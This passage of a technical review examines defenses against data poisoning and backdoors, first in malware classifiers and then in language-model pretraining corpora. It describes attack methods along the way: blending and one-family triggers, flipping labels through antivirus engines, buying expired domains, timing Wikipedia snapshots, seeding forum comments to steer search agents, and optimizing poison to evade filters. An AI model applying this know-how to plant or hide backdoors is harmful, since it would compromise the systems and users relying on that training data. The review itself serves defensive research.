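The simpler rule, stopping at 80%, did about as well on conspicuous triggers, except at the 2% poison rate, where it left attack success at 21%. It missed more of the poisoned samples that used the blending trigger.

Cluster scoring is the only one of these filters that clearly weakened a blending trigger. The evidence is thin because the results average only two runs and the trigger was already weak at the lower poison rates. Utomo and colleagues did not test cluster scoring against their stronger version of the trigger. It might work well against that version, because benign files that resemble malware should have a high loss even without a trigger. For the same reason, it would probably also remove many clean files that resemble malware.

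Losing clean data matters to a security company because it is held responsible for blocking harmless programs. After filtering, the classifier labeled between 2.0% and 2.4% of benign test files malicious. To lose less information, Severi and colleagues tried patching the suspicious files instead of deleting them, by overwriting their most important features with values from the clean set. This lowered the false alarm rate to between 1.6% and 1.8%, but it didn't remove the backdoor. With the blending trigger and a 1% poison rate, patching raised attack success to 36%, from 9% without any defense.

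The best rule also depends on the data in a way that would be hard to predict. Severi and colleagues ran the same defense on network traffic, where the task is to recognize computers in a botnet. With a tree-based classifier, stopping at 80% cut the success of the stronger attack from between 51% and 88% to at most 6.5%. The loss-drop rule, which had worked better on malware, left it between 30% and 53% at every poison rate except the lowest. With a neural network, stopping at 80% reduced the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it detects with the share of its alarms that are correct, to between 46% and 65%, compared with 86% or more for the trees. A defender with an unfamiliar dataset could plant a trigger in a copy of it and see which rule removes the poison, but this only tests the rule against triggers the defender thought of.

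### Ensembles and gates

Other defenses train several models and compare or combine their predictions. One of these, nested training, trains an ensemble of models on different subsets of the data and uses it to sanitize the full dataset. In their 2024 paper, Severi and colleagues say nested training was the only defense they knew of that was designed for security data, and they describe it as resource-intensive and harmful to the final model's performance.

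Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on the answer, so a single poisoned sample can influence only one vote. This gives a mathematical guarantee that a limited number of poisoned samples cannot change the answer. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the guarantee for an ensemble of 250 models covered half of the images, and only against an attacker who adds or removes at most nine training samples, while the malware attacks above used hundreds or thousands.

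*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) uses an ensemble to filter files before they enter the training set. The defender retrains regularly on a feed of new files. Three LightGBM models, trained on a separate part of the data, check each incoming file. One examines its byte distribution, another its text strings and the software libraries it uses, and the third its structure. A file enters the training set only if all three agree. This filter blocked 95.6% of the poisoned files, while the structural model alone would have blocked 94.2%. The filter let in 84.5% of the clean files.

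The 95.6% blocking rate applies only to the most heavily edited poison. Lighter edits did more damage when they got in. Files with two added entries in the table of imported functions lowered the retrained classifier's malware detection rate from 94.7% to 86.0%, while the heavily edited files lowered it only to 93.1%. Dolejš and colleagues say that the gate can also detect import table changes easily, but they don't give a blocking rate for the light edits alone. The damage may be smaller than it looks, because the retrained classifier needed a higher score to call a file malicious, and its false alarms fell from 3.2% to 0.9%. Its ability to rank malware above benign files, measured independently of the cutoff, barely changed.

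This study also used a different kind of poison, malware labeled as benign, which a model trained on good data could recognize as mislabeled. In a clean-label attack, the file really is benign, so the gate's models should normally agree with the label, though they might still catch a crude trigger. In their 2020 experiments, Severi and colleagues ran poisoned benign files through a neural network trained on clean data. When the triggers were conspicuous, the network often classified nearly all of the files as malware, so comparing its verdicts with the labels would have exposed them. With the blending trigger, its accuracy changed by only about 0.3%, so the same check would have found almost none.

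### What the filters depend on

Every successful filter here used a few features, 32 or 16 for malware and 4 for network traffic. This is reasonable as long as a trigger needs influential features to work. Severi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could adapt by mixing influential features with unimportant ones. The poisoned files might then no longer cluster together, although the backdoor would probably be weaker. An attacker could also use several triggers, each in its own group of files, or get part of the poison into the largest cluster, which the defense assumes to be clean. None of the results above includes an attacker who adapts to cluster scoring in these ways.

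Cluster scoring takes about sixteen rounds of training, and pretraining a large language model sixteen times to clean its corpus would be impractical. Language-model developers also have no equivalent of EMBER's table, in which each column has a fixed meaning and a decision tree can rank the columns by importance.

Cluster scoring assumes that all the poison is in the benign class, so it puts the entire malicious half of the data in the clean set without examining it. This assumption is no longer reasonable if an attacker can influence labels.

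### When the labels themselves are wrong

Mislabeling a small share of training files can badly weaken a malware classifier. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, replaced 0.5% of a training set with modified malware labeled benign. The share of such malware that evaded the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, show that antivirus engines, usually cited as the safeguard because they assign the labels, do not reliably prevent mislabeling. Small changes to a file can reverse an engine's verdict while barely changing the features the classifier uses. The classifier then learns the wrong label for that file and for others like it.

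This attack has no trigger. The attacker wants the classifier to misjudge particular files, either by letting malware through or by blocking a legitimate program. Yang and colleagues tested the attack on eight kinds of malware classifier and 60 target files, using combined labels from 13 antivirus engines, and 92% of attempts succeeded on average. With Microsoft Defender as the only source of labels, 98% succeeded.

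They then tried six defenses, including spectral signatures and Deep Partition Aggregation with five parts, but average attack success stayed between 82% and 93%. The filters deleted the most suspicious 5% of each class. Only 3.7% of the training data was poisoned, so a filter that ranked the files well could have removed most of the poison. But the poisoned files are valid programs that lie close to normal ones, and only their labels are wrong. Splitting the data failed because it left the proportion of poison unchanged. With up to 100 poisoned variants of each target, each part gets about 20 of them and a fifth of the clean data.

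On VirusTotal, a public service that scans files with dozens of engines, Yang and colleagues have so far fully succeeded only in getting benign programs labeled malicious. Their changes to malware greatly reduced the number of engines that flagged it, but did not reliably bring that number to zero. Cluster scoring would miss the mislabeled benign programs because they end up in the malicious half of the data, which the method never examines.

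Yang and colleagues recommend checks on where files and labels come from. A company should record the source of every file and keep public submissions apart from trusted collections. It should also look for near-duplicates and limit how many enter the training set, since the attack depends on many variants of one file. If the engines disagree about a file or its label has suddenly changed, the company should examine it more closely by running it or giving it to an analyst. These checks could expose poison whose features all look normal, but the researchers leave it to future work to measure how much the checks would catch.

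## Inspecting and repairing a trained malware classifier

A company can inspect its trained classifier for a backdoor even if its filters missed the poisoned data or it bought the classifier without the training data. Most inspection methods come from image recognition, where the model is usually a neural network that chooses among many classes. But malware classifiers have only two classes, and many consist of decision trees.

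### How the inspection methods work

*Neural Cleanse* looks for a shortcut into each class. For a class t, it searches for the smallest change that moves inputs of every kind into t. In an image, the change overwrites some pixels. In a list of yes-or-no features, such as those researchers use for Android apps, it switches some features on. The search minimizes

loss(f(x with m), t) + λ|m|

where m is the set of features to switch on, f is the classifier's output, |m| is the number of features in the set and λ is the penalty for each one. A backdoor is a ready-made shortcut, so the attacked class should need an unusually small change. If nine classes out of ten each need about 100 altered pixels and the tenth needs 12, an outlier test flags the tenth. The altered pixels also give the auditor an approximate copy of the trigger.

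*MNTD* (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) checks a model for backdoors without trying to find the trigger. The auditor trains thousands of "shadow" models, half of them clean and half with backdoors that use random triggers. The auditor then runs the same set of query inputs through every shadow model and trains a second classifier to predict from the outputs which models have backdoors. An optional step called query tuning adjusts the queries during this training to separate the two groups better. Finally, the auditor runs the queries through the suspect model, and the second classifier predicts from the outputs whether that model has a backdoor.

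*Activation clustering* needs both the training data and the trained model. The auditor runs every training sample through the network, records the activations of the last hidden layer, and uses them to split each class into two groups. In theory, the network classifies a poisoned file by its trigger and a clean file by its ordinary features, so the two should separate. A class looks suspicious if one group is much smaller than the other or the groups are far apart.

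### Two classes and decision trees

With two classes, Neural Cleanse produces only two trigger sizes, which are equally far from their average, so neither can be an outlier. Activation clustering may raise a false alarm, because the benign class can split into two natural groups without any poison.

Decision trees cause more basic problems. They have no hidden layers, so there are no activations to cluster. Their output changes in jumps, so a gradient-based search like that of Neural Cleanse doesn't work on them. Many repair methods also fail because they rely on fine-tuning, which isn't well defined for random forests or gradient-boosted trees, as Severi and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper.

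MNTD classifies a model from its outputs, so it can be applied to tree models. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested it on gradient-boosted trees trained on EMBER, using 4,608 shadow models trained on 2% of the clean data. The test set contained 128 clean and 128 backdoored classifiers. The backdoors came from the version of Severi and colleagues' 2020 attack whose trigger copies values common in benign files. MNTD reached an AUC of 0.92 with query tuning and 0.80 without it. AUC is the chance that a method scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

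Isolation Forest did little better than chance against that kind of trigger when it searched the training data, so a model audit can sometimes find what a data audit missed. But the conditions favored MNTD, because the poison rate was 4%, four times the rate in the filter experiments, and the auditor knew which 35 features an attacker could change. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program, is less encouraging. Its most successful method for malware classifiers had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against the Combined Greedy attack, apparently the same version of the 2020 attack.

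Even a high AUC doesn't settle the recall and false-positive rate at whatever cutoff an auditor chooses for a suspect model.

### A backdoor that protects one author's malware

The 2020 attack lets through any malware that carries the trigger. Yang, Chen and colleagues reasoned that malware authors have little incentive to protect anyone else's files, and that a narrower backdoor might be harder to detect. They designed a trigger that works in combination with traits that one author's programs already share. The trigger alone should have little effect on other malware.

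They tested it on 149,534 Android apps, about 90% of them benign, using a neural network with one hidden layer. The poison was about 100 correctly labeled benign apps, or 0.1% of the training set. For ten malware families, the trigger got 74% to 98% of the protected family's apps past the classifier. It also let through 9% to 66% of other malware, so the backdoor was much more selective for some families than for others. Performance on clean apps hardly changed.

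For comparison, the researchers also planted an ordinary backdoor that worked on any malware. The table gives the AUC of MNTD and of STRIP, which checks incoming files instead of the model. STRIP mixes each file's features with those of many clean files and flags the file as suspicious if the classifier's verdict stays the same. The last column covers three protected families.

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | One-family backdoor |
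|---|---|---|
| MNTD with query tuning | 0.960 | 0.518 to 0.545 |
| MNTD without query tuning | 0.836 | 0.508 to 0.557 |
| STRIP | 0.801 | 0.396 to 0.486 |

Since an outlier test was impossible, the researchers judged Neural Cleanse by comparing how many features it had to switch on in clean and backdoored classifiers. Making malware pass as benign took 21 features in the clean classifiers, and 28, 20 and 22 in the three backdoored ones. A combination of about 20 features can evidently fool a classifier that nobody has tampered with, so finding one isn't evidence of a backdoor. Making benign apps look malicious took only 6 to 8 features, so the smallest change pointed to the malicious class, which wasn't the backdoor's target.

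Activation clustering flagged the malware class in every model, clean or backdoored, although none of the poisoned apps were malware. In the benign class, its group-size rule flagged two of the three clean models and two of the three backdoored ones. Only one app in a thousand was poisoned, so a split into two groups was more likely to reflect some ordinary difference between apps than to separate the poisoned ones from the rest.

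Yang, Chen and colleagues attribute the attack's success mainly to its selectivity. Existing defenses assume that a trigger works on every sample in a class, but the trigger in this attack works on only some. The researchers add that some of these defenses suit images or many-class models better than sparse lists of app features, and that defenders have more to search because the trigger can use a wide range of features.

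Selectivity probably doesn't fully explain MNTD's failure. For one family, Cussul, the trigger also let through 66% of other malware, and MNTD still missed the backdoor. The lower poison rate, at most 0.2% compared with 4% in the EMBER test, may have left a fainter trace. MNTD also had less information about the triggers. For the ordinary backdoor, the shadow models' triggers came from the features most typical of benign apps, as the real triggers did. For the one-family backdoor, they came from all 10,000 features. But when the researchers built the trigger into working apps and gave MNTD the 2,171 features the attacker could use, its AUC with query tuning was still only 0.48 to 0.52.

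An auditor could instead scan for a separate backdoor in each malware family. The researchers expect attackers to get around this by dividing a family into smaller groups, each with its own trigger, or by protecting only new variants the auditor has never seen.

### Repair without detection

*SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, describes removal as a step after detection. A defender can also skip detection and treat every model as if it had a backdoor, as Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) propose for malware classifiers in *PBP*. Their defender has a neural network's weights and a small set of clean samples, but knows nothing about the trigger.

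PBP (post-training backdoor purification) is based on the observation that adding the trigger to malware shifts the activations of certain neurons in a backdoored network. The shift grows from layer to layer until the classification changes. A clean network shows no comparable shift. The defender can't observe the shift directly without the trigger, but the network's batch normalization layers may hold an indirect record of it. These layers rescale values as they pass through, and they store the mean and variance of the values they received in training, including those from poisoned samples.

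The defender first trains a new network from scratch on the clean samples, using the loss

L = L_CE + α Σ (‖μ − μ′‖ + ‖σ² − σ′²‖)

Here L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, μ and σ² are the means and variances of a layer's activations in the suspect network, μ′ and σ′² are those in the new one, and α weights the comparison, which is summed over all layers. The new network thus learns the normal task while matching the suspect network's activation statistics. PBP marks the 5% of neurons with the largest gradients during this training, on the theory that they matter most for reproducing the backdoor. It then discards the new network.

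Next, PBP adds random noise to the suspect network's weights and fine-tunes it on the clean samples. It alternates ordinary updates with reversed ones, which change the marked neurons' weights in the direction that increases the loss. The ordinary updates preserve the network's accuracy, while the reversed ones are supposed to erase the backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the weights converge if the learning rate is small enough, but their evidence that the backdoor disappears comes from experiments, not from this proof.

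According to the abstract, 1% of the training data was enough to cut attack success from 100% to almost zero. That result comes from the one-family attack on Android apps, with 983 clean samples.

| Poison rate | Attack success before repair | After | Accuracy before repair | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 82.9% | 2.9% | 98.5% | 91.3% |
| 1% | 86.6% | 0.7% | 98.6% | 92.9% |
| 2% | 99.0% | 4.0% | 98.6% | 94.0% |
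| 5% | 99.0% | 0.8% | 98.7% | 95.7% |

The loss of accuracy is more serious than it looks. About 90% of the apps are benign, so a program that called every app benign would score about 90%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss to benign apps that the repaired classifier calls malicious. If that accounts for all of it, the classifier in the first row wrongly flags an additional 8% or so of the benign apps. Few security companies could sell such a product. A classifier that labels more apps of every kind malicious will also catch more triggered malware, whether or not the backdoor is gone.

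With 10% of the training data, accuracy after repair was almost 97%, and attack success was between 1% and 13%. Another 20 rounds of ordinary training brought accuracy to between 97.5% and 98.2%, with attack success at 8% or less. Even the lowest poison rate in these tests was five times the 0.1% that the original attack normally used, so PBP's effect at that lower rate is unknown.

The results on EMBER are harder to interpret. Given 10% of the training data, PBP reduced the success rate of the 2020 attack from about 99% to between 15% and 18%, while five other fine-tuning methods left it above 99%. But the same trigger got 70% of malware past a classifier trained on clean data, so most of the 99% was ordinary evasion, and poisoning had added only about 29 percentage points. Removing only the backdoor would have brought the rate back to around 70%. PBP went far below that, so it must have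 changed how the classifier treats such files in general.

The backdoor that was harder to detect was easier to repair. At poison rates of 2% and 5%, one of the simpler fine-tuning methods cut the one-family backdoor's success rate to below 2% when given 10% of the data. None of the simpler methods affected the 2020 attack, which MNTD detects fairly well. The two attacks used different datasets, which may explain part of the difference, but a backdoor too faint to detect isn't necessarily hard to remove.

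### Collecting the clean samples

*Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) finds that repair methods generally still rely heavily on adequate clean data. For PBP, the variety of the samples matters as well as their number. When the clean Android set contained only 3 malware families, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. When it contained about 30 of the 323 families in the training data, the success rate fell to 0.6%. The proportion of malware matters too. With one malicious app for every hundred benign ones, the repaired classifier still let through 49% of triggered malware.

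In 2024, Severi and colleagues tested a different repair method, Selective Amnesia, on a neural network that recognizes botnet traffic. The method first fine-tunes the network on wrong labels until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the normal task with clean data. A clean set equal to 1% of the training data was too small to stop the attack. With 5%, the attack success rate fell from about 0.65 to 0.30. With 10%, it fell further, but the attack still sometimes worked.

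The researchers also had to adapt Selective Amnesia, which was designed for image models with many classes. It makes a network forget by training it on random wrong labels, which carry little information when there are many classes. A malware classifier has only two classes, so the wrong label is always the opposite one, and the network may learn to reverse its answers without forgetting what it knew. That could explain some of the weak result, though Severi and colleagues didn't test it. PBP appears to need less clean data, but the two studies used different attacks and datasets, and neither compared the methods directly.

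A poisoned file among the clean samples could also undermine the repair. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the defender can keep such files out, and leave their effect to future work. This assumption matters because the attack in *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) poisons the newly collected files that a company uses to fine-tune an existing detector. The attack strengthens the backdoor by altering benign programs so that they resemble malware to the detector, and the researchers report that representative defenses gave limited protection. The evidence for PBP comes from its designers and covers only two attacks, both now several years old, so an auditor should look for independent results on newer attacks before relying on it.

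### What a successful repair tells an auditor

Researchers can tell whether a repair worked because they planted the backdoor and can test its trigger. An auditor without the trigger can measure only accuracy on clean files, which was already normal before the repair. PBP marks 5% of the neurons in any network, including a clean one, so its marks are not evidence that a backdoor existed.

The auditor could plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, run the repair, and check whether that backdoor disappears, but this wouldn't prove that an unknown one is gone. One repair tested in *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), on a model that retrieves documents for a search agent, plants the defender's own backdoor and then trains it away. It removed the defender's backdoor completely but left the attacker's in place. The repair came from image classification, so a version designed for search might do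 better.

Comparing verdicts from before and after the repair might be more informative. If the repair worked, the verdict on malware that carries the trigger should change from benign to malicious, so an auditor could run the company's recent files through both versions of the classifier and give an analyst the files whose verdicts changed. Most would probably be false alarms, given how many benign files PBP misclassifies, and the check can only succeed if the attacker has already used the trigger. But if a group of these files turned out to be real malware with the same odd features, that would be good evidence of a backdoor.

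Without such evidence, the company doesn't know which files were poisoned or who supplied them. Malware classifiers need regular retraining, and if the poisoned files are still in the corpus, the next version will learn the backdoor again.

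## Screening the training data of a language model

A language-model developer has no table of fixed features to filter and can't afford to retrain the model repeatedly, so it can't use the malware filters directly. It does have a pipeline that turns web pages into training text, and it could add a check at each stage. Most of the existing stages are meant to improve the model, so they stop some kinds of poison by accident and miss others completely.

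### Where each document came from

The easiest control is to record each document's address, download date and cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the content does. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) shows why such records matter by describing two ways to alter a corpus without breaking into any system. The first applies to some large image datasets that publishers distributed only as lists of web addresses, leaving developers to download the images later. Some of the domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and serve different images. The paper estimates that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two popular datasets. The second way is to vandalize a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into one of the site's bulk-download snapshots, which are made on a predictable schedule. The snapshot keeps the vandalism even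 if a moderator soon repairs the live page.

A hash recorded when the dataset was compiled would expose the swapped images. Taking the snapshots in random order, or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to review them, would disrupt the timing of the Wikipedia attack. But a hash only proves that a document hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, so it will still match if the document was already poisoned by then.

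Newer attacks can work through comments on public pages, without an expired domain or good timing. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that adding as few as 13 words to one popular page, such as a Reddit thread, could get an invented product or restaurant into reports written by AI agents that search the web. These agents read the web live, but comments on public pages also end up in pretraining data, as Graf and colleagues estimated. Attackers now have a commercial motive as well. After an early version of the study became public, several online communities reported that people were planting text to influence chatbots, and changed how they moderate.

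Moderation can also take far longer than a developer would wait. Zhang and colleagues mention an editor of the Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went unnoticed for more than a decade.

A developer could exclude sites that anyone can edit. When the researchers blocked eight such sites for one agent, it lost 17% of the pages it would have retrieved, but the average quality rating of its reports fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers caution that these ratings poorly measure the value of users' first-hand accounts. A blocklist also misses smaller forums and hacked websites.

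Provenance records are probably most useful after another check has found a poisoned document. The developer can then pull everything that came from the same account or domain around the same date.

### Repeated text and strange text

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, stops an attacker who posts the same passage thousands of times. It would do little against the documents used by Souly and colleagues, which shared only a short trigger phrase. Deduplication tools generally look for longer shared passages, since otherwise they would delete every page that uses a common expression. An attacker can also have a language model reword a repeated message for each page.

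Many pipelines then discard low-quality text, which they often identify by its high perplexity. This should catch gibberish poison, because random tokens are extremely hard to predict. Scoring each document in short stretches would work better than averaging over the whole document, because the ordinary text at the start lowers the average. Gibberish poison, the attack with the best-measured threshold, may therefore be among the easiest to filter out.

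Perplexity filters can miss poison that is written fluently. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 snippets of user-written web text, each with poison appended, to 300 clean snippets of the same length. On all three measures of predictability they used, the poisoned snippets looked more fluent on average. The best measure, perplexity under the small language model GPT-2, had an AUC of 0.675, but only when low perplexity was treated as suspicious. A normal filter, which removes text with high perplexity, would have deleted more of the clean snippets than of the poisoned ones.

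This test used text retrieved by agents, not training data, and the clean snippets came from forums and similar sites, where people write carelessly. Poison might not look unusually fluent next to edited articles. An attacker can still write equally fluent text for a training corpus. Reversing the filter wouldn't be sensible, because it would remove the well-written text that developers most want to keep.

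### Removing a known topic

Content filters have worked at pretraining scale when the developer knew what to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from a corpus of 410 million documents and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 expert-selected scientific papers on the topic, then kept 6,178 terms that were much more typical of these papers than of general biology. They deleted every document in the main corpus that contained at least two of these terms.

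On a labeled test set, this blocklist had a recall of 98.2% and a precision of 44.0%, so more than half of the flagged documents were harmless. Given the make-up of the test set, these figures imply a false-positive rate of almost 70%. But the harmless test documents were deliberately difficult, and included general biology papers and web pages that already contained blocked terms. In the real corpus, the list flagged only 8.42% of all documents, or about 35 million. A random sample of the corpus is better for predicting how much data a filter will remove, since a test set built to be hard will greatly exaggerate the loss.

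O'Brien and colleagues also built a second stage, in which a small text classifier reviews the flagged documents and returns the harmless ones to the training data. They used it on the data for a final, shorter phase of training, where it reduced the share of removed documents from 9.36% to 4.96%. Running both stages on all the data would add 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

On a multiple-choice test of the topic, where guessing gets 25%, the model trained on unfiltered data scored 52.8% and the one trained on strictly filtered data scored 39.9%. Without the questions that could be answered from the choices alone, the scores were 43.2% and 34.7%. Further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about the topic did not fully restore the missing knowledge. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities from filtering.

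AI companies also filter weapons-related text, but they publish less about how well their filters work. OpenAI's 2025 model card for its open gpt-oss models says the company reused its GPT-4o filters to remove chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content from the pretraining data, but the card gives no error rates.

This kind of filtering doesn't transfer easily to an unknown trigger. O'Brien and colleagues had more than 24,000 papers that showed them what to look for, and the documents they wanted to remove shared a specialized vocabulary and weren't disguised to get past a filter. A trigger can be any phrase, on any topic, and the developer has no examples of it. If an attacker poisoned documents about cooking or football, the biology blocklist would probably flag no more of them than of other web text. Even at its average rate of 8.42%, about 916 of 1,000 poisoned documents would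 remain, but an audit would have to remove most of them.

A topic filter can also miss more documents than a filter for backdoor data and still work. The blocklist missed about 2% of the relevant test documents, so a large corpus filtered this way could easily still contain thousands of them, yet the models learned much less about the topic. By contrast, a few hundred poisoned documents that survive filtering can be enough to implant a backdoor. A developer can detect a failed topic filter by testing what the model knows, while testing for a backdoor requires the trigger.

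O'Brien and colleagues review studies in which models trained on data without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. Most implanted behaviors are tendencies of this kind. A content filter can still catch poisoned examples whose text is itself objectionable, such as a fine-tuning example that answers a harmful question, but it is much less likely to catch a planted response that looks like a harmless recommendation.

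### Judging what the data will teach

A language model can also screen the data for signs of manipulation that no word list covers. Running a large model on an entire pretraining corpus takes a lot of computation. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, a judge with 70 billion parameters would need almost two and a half times as much computation to read the *Deep Ignorance* data as it took to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model on it. A small classifier needs much less computation, but it requires labeled examples. Zhang and colleagues point out that no labeled collection of poisoned and genuine posts exists, that such a classifier would always lag behind new attacks, and that it would mistakenly remove real discussions that mention a brand.

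Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for a large judge model to read. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a prompt that shows a judge a dataset and asks how a model fine-tuned on it would change, even on questions unrelated to the data. The judge must make each prediction specific enough to test and tie it to a feature of the data. An auditor could use the same format and check the predictions on the trained model. But a judge that sees only the data will miss some effects. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, describe a fine-tuned model that became broadly misaligned in a way its training data alone did not predict. Their method uses the fine-tuned model as well as the data.

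Interpretability tools offer a more quantitative forecast. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, analyze preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response. They run the responses through a language model and use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the model's activations into features, many of which match recognizable concepts. They group related features into concepts, and group the training examples by what their responses are about. For each example, u measures how much more a concept appears in the chosen response than in the rejected one. They then compute

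Δ = (average u inside a group of examples) − (average u outside it)

A large positive Δ means the data rewards the concept in that group more than elsewhere. The subtraction matters because chosen responses tend to be longer and so activate more features of every kind. The researchers keep only results with the same sign in both halves of the data.

They tested the forecasts on Dolci, a public preference dataset, by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on it with DPO. Their predictions for concepts across the dataset closely matched the changes in the model's responses (R² = 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). The analysis also showed that Dolci's preferences favor complying with some unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe. Nobody had specified this behavior in advance, so the method can reveal behaviors that auditors did not think to look for, before training begins.

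A backdoor would be harder to find this way. A second version of the analysis looks for behaviors tied to particular kinds of prompt, but its R² was only 0.58. The groups of prompts it identified often made up about 0.1% of the data, and Bhalla and colleagues note that a group that small may not noticeably change the model. The autoencoder would also need features that respond to the trigger, which is doubtful for an arbitrary string. In a separate experiment, the researchers planted traits in 5% of the data, including a habit of mentioning goblins, but they were testing ways to suppress traits they already knew about. The forecasts also require pairs of chosen and rejected responses, which pretraining text lacks.

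With any screening method, the model used to judge the data should preferably not have been trained on it. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured how much this matters for a label-only attack on image classifiers. Their check flags an image if its label differs from those of similar images. When they measured similarity using the internal features of a network trained on the poisoned labels, the check had an AUC of 0.546, barely better than guessing. With features from a public image model that had never seen the labels, the AUC was 0.967. The poisoned network had learned to treat the mislabeled images as similar to their new class.

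It is harder to find an independent model to judge web text, since most language models were trained on much the same web data. Dey and Islam also found that a better detection score doesn't guarantee a safer model. In one comparison, attacks succeeded 2.6 times as often after retraining when the data was filtered with the method that had the higher AUC. A frontier developer can't retrain the full model for every filter, so it would usually have to rely on detection scores or on much smaller test models.

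### Attackers who plan for the filter

Most tests of a filter use attacks that are not designed to evade it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, argue that such tests give a false sense of security. They studied linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a single weighted sum of the features, and an attacker who wants to raise the overall error rate. The defender filters the data in one of five ways before training. Some filters delete points far from their class average or their nearest neighbors, and another deletes points on which a trained model has a high loss.

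None of the earlier attacks that the researchers tested got past these filters. They then treated the filter as part of the attacker's problem:

maximize L(θ; D_test), subject to |D_p| = ε|D_c| and s(x) < τ for every x in D_p

L is the error, on test data D_test, of a classifier with weights θ trained on the data that remains after filtering. D_p is the poison, whose size is limited to a fraction ε of the clean data D_c. s(x) is the filter's suspicion score, and τ is the score at which it deletes a point. Any solution evades the filter by design. A filter that searches for isolated points misses poisoned points placed close together, because they have near neighbors. To evade the loss filter, the attacker first picks bad target weights for the classifier, then chooses poisoned points that those weights fit well.

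With 3% poisoned data, the error of a spam filter trained on the Enron emails rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a movie review classifier rose from 12% to 29%. The attack had little effect on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the number of features and the separation between classes affect a dataset's vulnerability.

These percentages are weak evidence about language models. An attacker who wants to ruin a classifier's overall accuracy has to move its whole decision boundary, which takes a lot of poisoned data placed near the limit of what the filter allows. In a pretraining corpus, 3% would be billions of tokens, far more than a simple backdoor needs. The attackers in the 2018 experiments also knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure. Nobody outside a frontier laboratory knows all that, and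 nobody could solve the attack's optimization problem for a model that costs millions to train. Deduplication would also remove many of the repeated points that some of these attacks rely on.

But a backdoor attacker doesn't need the optimization. Simple, hand-designed documents work, and the attacker only has to find a version that passes the filter. Several pipelines are public, so an attacker can run candidate documents through them and keep those that pass. Ordinary writing also varies widely, which makes poisoned documents easier to hide. The blending triggers that got past most malware filters also suggest that attackers can evade screening, as does the less recognizable poison of Hu and colleagues. The objection therefore seems to apply here too, even though the error rates don't. Recall measured on old attacks only covers attackers who didn't try to avoid the filter.

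In a 2018 study, filtering by loss greatly reduced the damage from all three attacks when the defender trained with a different algorithm or loss function from the one the attacker had expected. Attackers can test an attack in advance only against a filter whose details they know or can easily guess, so developers have some reason to keep their thresholds private and vary their checks.

### Tracing a behavior back to documents

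If a trained model does something suspicious, data attribution can help find the documents responsible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes one approach, verbatim attribution, which searches the corpus for text that matches the model's output. This is simple, and a developer who knows the trigger can search for the trigger too. But the matching text may not be in the corpus. *Winter Soldier* (2025) reports that poison making up less than 0.005% of the pretraining data taught a model a secret sequence that appeared nowhere in the corpus.

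Gradient-based attribution estimates how each training document changed the model. The classic version, the influence function, is

I(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where z is a training document, q is an example of the suspicious behavior and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how training on z pushes the weights, and the matrix H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. The result estimates how the loss on q would change if z counted slightly more in training. A strongly negative value means that z made the behavior more likely.

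Using gradients takes a lot of storage and computation. A gradient has one number for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing one for each of the 410 million documents in the *Deep Ignorance* corpus would take almost six million terabytes. *Bergson* (2026), which presents an open-source attribution library, notes that many methods, applied naively, can need an unrealistic amount of memory even for fine-tuning datasets. Compression saves storage, but calculating a gradient for every document still takes about as much computation as another pass through training.

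The scores may also be too imprecise to pick out 250 documents. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) applied attribution to OLMo3-7B, a model with a public corpus. They report that scores for single documents are too noisy to identify even which regions of the corpus support a given capability. A backdoor might be easier to trace than a broad skill because far fewer documents cause it, but they did not test this.

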